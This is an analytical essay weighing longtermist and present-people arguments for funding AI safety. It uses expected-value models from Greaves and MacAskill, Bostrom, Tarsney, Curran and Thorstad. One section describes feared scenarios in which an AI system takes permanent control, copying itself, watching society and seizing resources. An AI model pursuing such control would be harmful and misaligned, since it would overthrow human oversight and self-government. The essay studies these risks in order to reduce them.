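# Is the case for prioritising AI safety a longtermist argument, and how far does it depend on estimates of existential risk?

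## What the question asks and how the sums are done

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, above all through humans losing control of them. People who want governments and donors to prioritise it usually give one of two reasons. Some argue that an AI disaster that ended humanity would also prevent every later generation from existing, and since those generations could contain trillions of people, even a small reduction in the risk would be worth a great deal. Others argue that the same disaster would kill people alive now, and that this alone is reason enough to spend more on preventing it.

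The appeal to later generations comes from longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill settled on that wording in a 2021 note to the post *‘Longtermism’*, and defined strong longtermism as the view that it is "the" key priority rather than "a" key priority. A longtermist can therefore rank the far future alongside poverty or disease, while a strong longtermist thinks it usually outweighs them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give a stricter version in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about a century from now.

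An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period. The second half of the definition covers disasters with survivors. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the world permanently, and a nuclear war after which people live at subsistence level and never rebuild. A war that killed billions would not qualify if humanity eventually recovered. For anyone who counts only people alive today, the number of deaths matters more than whether the event meets this definition.

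### Needed, sufficient, and does it change anything?

The question of whether the case for AI safety is "a longtermist argument" has several parts. One is whether the case needs longtermism, which it doesn't if it still works when later generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for US government spending does work on those terms. They also think the longtermist argument "overshoots" as a basis for policy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for minuscule cuts in risk, which voters would not accept. Their conclusion is about governments and might not hold for a private donor.

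Longtermism alone does not commit someone to prioritising AI safety. A person can care a great deal about the far future and still doubt that AI threatens it, or that anyone knows how to reduce the threat, and so might put the money into preventing pandemics or invest it for later use. Many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about AI risk therefore weaken the case for longtermism itself and make work on poverty, global health and climate change look relatively better.

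Finally, longtermism might be true but make little practical difference if concern for living people already justifies a large safety budget. Shulman and Thornley still expect a strong longtermist government to spend more in total and to build refuges from which survivors could restart civilisation. It would probably also move some money to AI and pandemics from nuclear war, which they think is much more likely to kill billions than to end humanity's prospects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) argues that the standard longtermist argument supports only a modest conclusion, that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct far more resources to existential risks from technology. That might take less than 2% of world output and leave most everyday decisions unchanged. Greaves and Tarsney add that if reducing those risks is the only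 good way to help the far future, it would be more informative to talk about existential risk than about longtermism.

### What it means to prioritise

For a government, prioritising AI safety means spending more on it than it does now, and the usual test is whether the benefits to citizens exceed the cost. Many programmes can pass that test at once, so AI safety doesn't have to be the best use of government money. A donor with $10,000 faces a harder test. Money given to AI safety can't also pay for malaria nets, so AI safety has to beat the best alternative use of the donation.

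A legislature or a group of governments negotiating a treaty may spend very little money on delaying AI. The main loss is what people go without in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation could deprive present citizens of cures for diseases, among other things. Delay may therefore protect living people from a catastrophe, but it may also leave some of them to die of illnesses that AI would have helped to cure.

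### The shared formula

Nearly all the calculations in this debate have the same form:

value of safety work = fall in the probability of catastrophe × value of what would be lost

One then compares the result with the cost of the work and the best other use of the money. This is an expected value calculation, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3.

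The fall in probability has to be absolute, measured in percentage points. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns that it is easy to confuse this with a relative fall. A drop from 10% to 9% is an absolute fall of one percentage point and a relative fall of one tenth. If the risk started at only 0.01%, the same relative fall would be worth a thousandth as much. Estimates of existential risk, which differ by orders of magnitude, affect the sum because no programme can remove more risk than there is.

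Suppose a safety programme cuts the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. Shulman and Thornley's cautious guess is that a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would achieve a cut of the same size, though their figure is for catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. If we count only the people alive now, about 8.2 billion, the programme saves 0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million lives in expectation. That figure is an average over a 1 in 1,000 chance that the programme saves everyone and a 999 in 1,000 chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

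Counting later generations as well requires an estimate of how many people there will be. Greaves and colleagues start from the roughly one billion years, or ten million centuries, that the Earth should remain habitable. With ten billion people in each century, that makes 100,000 trillion people. They assume humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, so the expected number is 100 trillion. They consider this conservative because it ignores shorter futures and any settlement of space. Greaves and MacAskill get the same number by assuming ten billion people a century for a million years, which is roughly how long a typical mammal species lasts.

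If 100 trillion people are at stake, the same cut of 0.1 percentage points in risk saves 100 billion expected lives. That is about 12,000 times the figure for people alive today, and the whole difference comes from counting future people.

### How small can the probability be?

The two counts give very different results when the reduction in risk is tiny. Greaves and colleagues estimate that the best health charities save roughly 4 lives per £10,000. At that rate £1 billion would save 400,000 lives, if the charities could use that much money equally well. The table gives the expected lives saved by £1 billion of safety work, for three guesses at how much it would reduce the risk of extinction.

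| Cut in risk from £1 billion | Counting 8.2 billion people | Counting 100 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000) | 8.2 million | 100 billion |
| 0.001 percentage points (1 in 100,000) | 82,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.000001 percentage points (1 in 100 million) | 82 | 1 million |

In the top row, safety work does more good than the health charities on either count, so a donor who believed that figure would not need longtermism to prefer it. The middle row uses the cut that Greaves and colleagues suppose for AI. On their count, a £10,000 donation does as much good as saving 10,000 lives. If only people alive now count, it saves 0.82 of a life, and the health charities do about five times as much good. In the bottom row, safety work does far less good than the health charities if only living people count, but still does more on the longtermist count. The two options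 break even at a cut of about 1 in 20,000 if only living people count, and 1 in 250 million if the 100 trillion do.

Some people will see this as a reason to distrust the larger sum. Greaves and MacAskill accept that one of the more plausible ways for their argument to fail is that the right decision theory doesn't favour pursuing tiny chances of enormous payoffs. They think this worry has less force for a society than for one donor. If $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, that chance is higher than the one many people act on when they fasten a seat belt. A donor who gives $10,000 buys a proportional share of that chance, one in ten billion, and it's hard to find ordinary decisions that depend on odds that small.

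Even with 100 trillion future lives at stake, spending on AI safety can save fewer expected lives per dollar than malaria nets if the risk is small and hard to reduce. Greaves and MacAskill consider a case in which the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance. The money then saves 10,000 expected lives, at $100,000 each, whereas malaria nets save a life for about $4,000. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they admit that the point is contentious. The case still shows that longtermism alone is not enough to justify prioritising AI safety.

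The 100 trillion figure also assumes that humanity survives every later danger, and Thorstad objects that work done today mostly affects the risk in this century and those close to it. Applying his point to the estimate above, a constant risk would have to be below one in a million per century for humanity to have a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. He notes that many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%. To hold both figures, they need to give some chance to the time of perils hypothesis, which says that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. The larger sum depends heavily on this hypothesis.

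### Whose lives, whose money, and when

Which of the two counts to use depends mostly on one's moral view. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Greaves and colleagues summarise this as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". On this view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss. On an impersonal view, that absence is a further loss, because possible future lives count too. The figure of 8.2 billion simplifies the person-affecting count by leaving out children who will be born whatever anyone decides.

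AI complicates this division. In many feared scenarios, AI systems or a dictator using them take permanent control while a large population lives on, perhaps including conscious machines. Greaves and MacAskill argue that preventing such an outcome would improve future lives without much changing their number, so many people who are unmoved by extinction should still care about preventing it. On the strictest person-affecting views, even this argument fails, because different individuals would exist in each future and nobody would be better or worse off. Someone who rejects the 100 trillion as a measure of what extinction destroys may therefore still have reason to care about the far future.

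Governments also need to put lives and costs in the same units. They use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected life saved. The US Department of Transportation sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Roughly, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is based on what people alive today will pay for their own safety, and it does not include any value for the existence of later generations.

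The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which costs and benefits count for less the later they arrive. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gives an example in which a $200 million cost, discounted at 7%, becomes $187 million if it falls a year later and $163 million if it falls three years later. The choice of rate is political as well as technical. Guidance from 2003 set rates of 3% and 7%, and the Biden administration replaced them with a uniform 2% in 2023, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House budget office brought the 2003 guidance back in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

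Discounting future lives at even the lowest of these rates would remove most of the far future's value. Ten billion people a century is 100 million new lives a year. Discounted at 2%, that stream adds up to only 5 billion lives even if it never ends, which is fewer than the number of people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument would fail given even a modest preference for earlier well-being over later. Greaves and colleagues accept discounting for money, because people expect to be richer later and an extra pound will then matter less to them, but they reject it for pain and happiness. They think it is clearly better to spare two people from torture in a hundred years' time than one person in ten years' time, whereas discounting suffering at 2% a year would favour sparing the one. Discounting weakens the argument from people now alive much less, since the deaths it concerns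 could come soon. Even at 7%, a life saved ten years from now counts for about half as much as one saved today.

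## The argument from the size of the future: Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill

An estimate of 100 trillion future people assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people there could be if it did. Philosophers call his argument astronomical waste, because it starts from the fact that stars are burning now with nobody using their energy.

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. He got a much larger number by imagining minds that run on computers. One star could power perhaps 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, every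 second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives on the smaller estimate and about 10²⁹ on the larger.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as much total wellbeing as possible should care far more about safety than about faster technological progress, even though those numbers seem to make speed the most urgent goal. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now might delay settlement by years or decades, whereas extinction would lose the whole of that future. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout. Raising the probability of reaching it by one percentage point is then worth a hundredth of it, or ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of that length in exchange. Bostrom puts the acceptable delay at "over 10 million years".

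On the same assumptions, a more realistic delay of ten years would lose one hundred-millionth of the future, so it would be justified if it lowered existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million. Bostrom valued a cut of that size in 2013, in a passage that Greaves and MacAskill quote in the 2019 draft of their paper. He took 10¹⁶ lives as the minimum that an existential catastrophe would destroy, so the cut would be worth at least 100 million lives.

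The 2003 argument applies most directly to decisions about delaying a technology. By its reasoning, a utilitarian legislature should accept almost any delay that makes humanity's survival more likely, but the legislature would need other evidence that a particular delay would do so. A donor or a finance ministry can't use the argument alone to decide what to fund, because it includes no estimate of how much risk a dollar removes.

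### What a life costs

Greaves and MacAskill supply estimates of that kind. Their definition of strong longtermism requires the best options to do much more good in the far future than in the near future, so they compare the best far-future use of money they can find with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. Their definition is met if the far-future option does many times more good per dollar without harming people in the near term. They judge each option by what people can know when they choose, so the claim is about expected rather than actual benefits.

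Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future people is 10²⁴. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, and their "restricted" estimate, which assumes humanity stays on Earth, is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. The main estimate depends heavily on unlikely futures. A 1 in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself add 10³² lives to the expected number, so the largest future that someone takes at all seriously tends to determine the total. Greaves and MacAskill offer the lower figures because they understand why readers might not want the argument to rest on such unlikely futures.

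Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hitting the Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would reduce this risk by 5%. Finding the remaining asteroids might cost $1.2 billion. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, puts the resulting fall in extinction risk at 1 in 300 billion. With 10¹⁸ lives ahead, that would save about 3.3 million lives in expectation, at $360 each. Earlier detection work was more cost-effective. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had found most of the large asteroids by 2012 for $71 million, or about $2,000 per life even on the restricted estimate of future lives.

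For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill settle on a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the next century, though the estimates they draw on run from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would remove 1% of that risk.

Greaves and MacAskill changed the basis for their AI figure between versions of the paper. In the 2019 draft, they simply supposed that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. They assumed a quadrillion (10¹⁵) future lives, so the money would save ten billion lives in expectation, at ten cents each. A $10,000 donation would save 100,000 lives, compared with about three if it bought malaria nets at the price they quote.

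The 2021 paper keeps the figure of 0.001% but derives it from two estimates. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, which they regard as highly conservative because expert judgements tend to fall between 1% and 10%. They then estimate that spending $1 billion would remove at least 1% of this risk, and 1% of 0.1% is 0.001%. On the restricted estimate, which has a tenth as many future lives as the 2019 draft, saving a life costs $1. A version of the paper appears as the second chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025).

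The table converts the 2021 estimates into a cost per expected life, for comparison with $4,000 for malaria nets.

| Spending | 10²⁴ lives ahead | 10¹⁸ lives ahead | 10¹⁴ lives ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids, $1.2 billion | under 1 cent | $360 | $3.6 million |
| Health systems against pandemics, $250 billion | under 1 cent | 55 cents | $5,500 |
| AI safety, $1 billion | under 1 cent | under 1 cent | $1 |

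If humanity stays on Earth, further asteroid detection is poor value for money and pandemic spending is slightly less cost-effective than malaria nets. Only AI safety is clearly more cost-effective than the nets, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety work achieves, so the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is their own judgement. Even if they overestimated the effect of the money by a factor of 4,000, AI safety would still match the nets.

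That estimate also reflects conditions in 2020, when the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. A further billion dollars should do less good once others have funded the most promising work. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. The results in every column of the table would also be less favourable if later dangers shrink the expected future as much as Thorstad argues.

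### People who never come to exist

All these sums treat a life that never begins as a loss on a par with a death. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, even without that premise, extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion lives in progress. He thought this would be a disaster in the same broad class as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with a person-affecting view should therefore treat existential risk as very important, but would have to compare it with other causes case by case.

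Bostrom added that some people alive today might benefit from technology that halts ageing, and so live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. A catastrophe would take far more than 40 years of life from them, but so would a long delay, because they would die of old age before the technology arrived. On a person-affecting view, speed therefore has real weight against safety. He returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on superintelligence.

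Greaves and MacAskill rely here on scenarios in which an AI system or a dictator takes permanent control of a large population. They expect such a regime to last because the usual causes of political change would be missing. An AI ruler could copy itself indefinitely and watch every part of society. A human dictator could hand power to an AI successor with the same goals, and with an AI army there would be no human soldiers to stage a coup. Greaves and MacAskill think either ruler might want to settle other stars, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach.

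This makes AI the part of their case least weakened by doubts about whether unborn lives count as losses. Even someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, and so thinks preventing extinction is a bad idea, could accept it. But the figure of $1 per life doesn't carry over, because the 0.1% chance covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, including extinction itself. Someone who doesn't count unborn lives as losses would need to know how much of that 0.1% consists of bad futures with large populations, which Greaves and MacAskill don't specify, and how much worse those lives would be.

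### Whether small claims add up

One can accept that future people count fully and still deny that tiny benefits to each of them can add up to something more important than one person's life. The multiplication in the table assumes that they can. Greaves and MacAskill's claim about what people ought to do depends on the same assumption. They argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral rule forbids it.

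In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran raises an objection from contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and contractualists compare those complaints one at a time, so no number of people with headaches can outweigh one person who is dying.

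Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease. Giving everyone a cheap pill would remove the risk and save 5,000 lives in expectation. The same resources could instead pay for an expensive treatment that is almost certain to save Arthur, who already has the disease. If contractualists look at each person's prospects in advance, they would favour saving Arthur, because nobody in the large group has more at stake than a 0.005% chance of death.

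They can also consider what is likely to happen to somebody, even if nobody knows who. If the 100 million risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and together they have a stronger case than Arthur. That defence fails when everyone faces the same event, such as an asteroid strike, and Curran puts AI catastrophe in the same category. If the 0.005% is the chance of one disaster that kills all 100 million, there is a 99.995% chance that nobody will die even without the pill. Each complaint has to be discounted by that amount, which leaves it far weaker than Arthur's.

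One objection to contractualism is that governments should surely protect cities from volcanoes. Curran takes the case of ten million people living under a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing them all, and accepts that contractualism seems to favour saving a single dying patient over protecting them. One reply is that a country runs many such projects, and together they are very likely to save someone. Another is that protection against volcanoes works, and its chance of saving anyone is low only because eruptions are rare, so the chance rises over a longer period. Curran thinks neither reply helps most longtermist projects, because people have so little control over the far future that a programme would need an impractical number of projects to be likely to succeed.

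Greaves and MacAskill's AI figure fits neither description neatly. They assume that catastrophe is unlikely (0.1%) and that the work would usually fail to prevent it (99 times in 100), and both assumptions lower the odds of success. If the chance of a catastrophe is much higher than 0.1%, a low chance of success comes mainly from weak safety measures, and Curran's objection applies fully. Better measures would make the AI case more like the volcano case. If each billion dollars cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, a trillion dollars would cut it by only one percentage point.

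Greaves and MacAskill reply that this kind of objection rules out too much. Enlisting in Britain in the Second World War, voting and joining a protest each make almost no difference to any other individual's prospects, yet at least some of these acts seem to be duties. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to save many identifiable people. Curran also admits that strict contractualism has problems. It would prefer one certain rescue to a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, even though such a programme ought to be worth considering. This trouble with ordinary disaster planning makes the theory hard to accept.

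The objection doesn't depend on when people are born, since everyone under Curran's volcano is alive today. Anyone who rejects the longtermist sum because small claims don't add up must also reject multiplying a small cut in AI risk by the 8.2 billion people now living, so the objection is no reason to prefer the case based on present people over the longtermist one.

### Small chances of enormous gains

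Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Critics call a theory fanatical if it always favours gambles like this once the possible benefit is large enough. Thornley notes that spending $1 billion on AI for a 1 in 100,000 chance of success might look fanatical when the money could help many people with near certainty.

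The best defence of following expected value is that the alternatives also have strange results. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2020 argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which connects a safe option to a long shot by a series of small steps. The safe option saves a thousand lives for certain. Each step lowers the chance of success by 1% and multiplies the number of lives saved by ten, which looks like an improvement. After about 2,750 steps the chance of success is one in a trillion. If every step was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the safe option. Anyone who disagrees has to say that at some step no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of saving them. Beckstead and Thomas show that this view leads to extreme caution in some cases, and can make the right choice depend on distant events that the choice doesn't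 affect.

This makes fanaticism awkward to reject without making the long shot attractive. Greaves and MacAskill describe research on alternatives to expected value as embryonic, and they conclude only tentatively in favour of expected value. How much that matters depends on how small the probabilities are.

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) uses a model to compare two ways to spend $1 million. The first, public health programmes in poor countries, would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The second is work to reduce existential risk, for which Tarsney chose numbers that make the longtermist case difficult. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total, so it raises the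 chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 2 in 100 trillion.

Tarsney then considers how long the benefit would last, counting from the year 3022. Humanity might survive one catastrophe only to die out in a later one, or, if it did die out, another intelligent species might evolve and take its place. After either event, the original rescue no longer makes a difference. Tarsney combines the chances of both into one yearly rate, which works like a discount rate on the future.

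If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion healthy life-years annually, the grant yields 0.00012 expected life-years for each year the benefit lasts. The benefit would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the health programmes. If people instead start settling other stars in 3022 and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the population keeps growing and the benefit needs to last only about 7,400 years. Tarsney finds the first requirement extremely demanding and the second plausible but far from certain.

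Allowing for uncertainty reverses the result. Tarsney gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance. If it happens, he gives another one-in-a-thousand chance that events which cancel the benefit occur no more than once in a million years on average. The chance of both is one in a million, but the future would then be so large that even this small chance makes the longtermist grant worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. A further one-in-a-million chance that computers around each star run vast numbers of happy minds raises this to about 160 billion times.

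The longtermist grant has the higher expected value, but perhaps only because of outcomes with a combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less. If someone ignored outcomes that unlikely, the health programmes would come out ahead. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to worry about this. He has also proposed a less demanding decision rule, which forbids an option only if an alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. Because people don't know how much value the universe contains whatever they do, this rule can still require them to take long shots at moderate odds, but it often lets them ignore minuscule ones. On his pessimistic numbers, work on existential risk is a borderline case.

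### When the odds need not be tiny

Tarsney's result depends heavily on how much he assumes $1 million can reduce the risk. For that sum, a proportional share of Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate would be 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times his figure. With that number in the Earthbound version of his model, the benefit has to last only about 170 years after 3022, provided that people who escape the AI catastrophe also survive the other dangers until that year. The result then no longer depends on space settlement or computer minds.

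The same goes for the number of future people. One billion dollars spent on malaria nets saves 250,000 lives. If the same sum spent on AI safety cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would do as much good once 25 billion lives were at stake, or about 250 years of people at ten billion a century. Someone who accepts the AI estimate therefore has to care about people not yet born, but can ignore space settlement and nearly all of the next million years. If $1 billion buys only a 1 in 100 million cut, the future has to contain 25 trillion people, or 250,000 years' worth, and the argument depends on both a very small probability and a very long future.

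The worry about tiny probabilities also depends on who is deciding. Shulman and Thornley guess that a ten-year US programme would cut catastrophic risk by 1 in 1,000, and governments routinely deal with odds like that. A legislature that would change the risk by a whole percentage point by delaying AI isn't acting on a tiny probability either. The worry is hardest to answer for a single donor, whose $10,000 buys only one chance in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill's closest everyday comparison is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. They are inclined to trust the verdict for society as a whole over intuitions about very small probabilities. A donor who doesn't share that inclination could consistently want the government to fund AI safety while giving their own money to malaria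 nets.

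## Thorstad's model: when a higher risk makes reducing it worth less

Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a high existential risk usually weakens the longtermist case for reducing it, although people who want more work on the problem often start by arguing that the risk is high. He developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that expected value is the right guide. His objection is about how long humanity can expect to survive.

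He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, which makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same existential risk, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, which gives:

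expected value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v. Risk works like a discount rate, even for someone who cares equally about people at all times. A risk of 20% a century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22% a year.

Suppose safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. So the work is worth:

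f × r × v/r = f × v

In Thorstad's model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half the value of a century, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also a shorter expected future to save. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one century.

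An absolute cut of size a is worth a × v/r, which falls as the risk rises. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% a century, and 0.005v if it is 20%. With ten billion people a century, 0.005v is 50 million expected lives. If the risk stayed at 20% permanently, the longtermist count of expected lives saved would be only about six times the count for living people alone, instead of 12,000 times.

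For a donor who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what $1 billion achieves in AI safety, the cost of saving a life rises from $1 to $2,000. That is still half the cost with malaria nets, but it leaves little room for error. For a legislature considering whether to delay AI, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v, the value of five years of human life at its present level. On Bostrom's assumptions, the same cut was worth ten million years.

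The opposite holds if we count only people alive today. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth saves 164 million of them in expectation, compared with 16.4 million for a 2% risk. A government that counts only its present citizens therefore has more reason to act when the risk is high. Thorstad allows that some safety work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits for present people alone.

Even for a longtermist, the value of reducing risk now depends on how dangerous this century is compared with later ones. If this century's risk is r₁ and every later century's is r, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v × r₁/r. Evidence that AI is dangerous this century therefore strengthens the case for prioritising AI safety, unless it also suggests that later centuries will be just as dangerous.

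### Growth in value, and cuts that last

Later centuries might contain more people with better lives. Suppose the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one. A relative cut is then worth f × v/r, by the same steps. If that century is worth N² times as much, the cut is worth f × v(2 − r)/r². Thorstad also considers value growing with the cube of time, roughly what would happen if people settled the stars in every direction at a steady speed. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

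| Growth in value | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes safety work more valuable at every level of risk, but it also makes that value fall more steeply as risk rises. Raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% divides the value of the cut by 100 under linear growth and by about 11,000 under quadratic growth. Under cubic growth, the cut is still worth a fairly large 60.5v at a 20% risk, but this figure assumes that expansion starts at once. At that level of risk, humanity will probably have died out before settlement begins if it is many centuries away.

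If the value of each century grows exponentially, the expected value of the future can become infinite. At a 20% risk per century, this happens if value grows by at least 25% a century, which is only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad considers permanent exponential growth implausible. Income per person is about $12,000 a year, and if it grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Even at 0.22% a year, the value of a century would grow about 46 billion times over the same period.

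Safety work might also reduce risk in later centuries. If an institution founded today removed all existential risk for the next five centuries, it would add 5v in the model without growth. Permanently cutting the risk in every century by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent cut of one-tenth is worth as much as five-ninths of a century, and a cut of nine-tenths is worth as much as 45 centuries.

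### A dangerous period that ends

All these cases assume that the risk stays high unless someone reduces it. The time of perils hypothesis drops that assumption. Thorstad models it as N centuries with a high risk r, starting with this one, followed by a lower risk q for ever. After those N centuries, the future is worth V_SAFE = v(1 − q)/q.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f again raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Humanity then has to survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which has a probability of (1 − r)^(N−1), before it reaches the safe period. The gain from reaching that period is:

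r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_SAFE

The cut also adds at most f × v during the dangerous centuries, so if its total value is very large, almost all of that value must come from the safe period. The table shows the value of a 10% relative cut when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of danger | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
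| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, the cut is worth 16 centuries. The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160 for this case, but his table lists that figure under a later risk of 0.01%.

How long the danger lasts matters so much because the chances of surviving each century multiply. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should put a lot of effort into surviving, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

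If the risk falls to 0.01% a century after the dangerous period, humanity then lasts a million years on average. With ten billion people a century, that gives 100 trillion people, the figure in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. If each dangerous century carries a 20% risk, a longtermist should count 80% of those people when the danger lasts two centuries, 13% when it lasts ten, 1.4% when it lasts twenty, and about 1 in 56,000 when it lasts fifty.

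A higher risk doesn't always make a relative cut less valuable in this model. In the expression r(1 − r)^(N−1), the first factor rises with the risk and the second falls. The slope is (1 − r)^(N−2) × (1 − Nr), which is positive until r reaches 1/N, so the value peaks at a risk of 50% if the danger lasts two centuries, 20% if it lasts five, and 10% if it lasts ten.

If the danger lasts only one century, the second factor disappears and the value of a proportional cut keeps rising with the risk. With a later risk of 0.01%, cutting a 10% risk by a tenth is worth 100v, and cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 200v. An absolute cut is worth the same in this case however high the risk is. So someone who thinks AI is the main danger, and that the danger will last only this century, can believe the risk is very high without weakening the longtermist case.

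### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will be short. Most people who put existential risk near 20% attribute it to new technology, and later technology will presumably be more powerful. A drop from 20% to 0.01% would be a 2,000-fold reduction.

One hope is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote of a "time of perils", thought technological power had outgrown wisdom. Ord suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would represent at most twenty times as many people as any of them, and so have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

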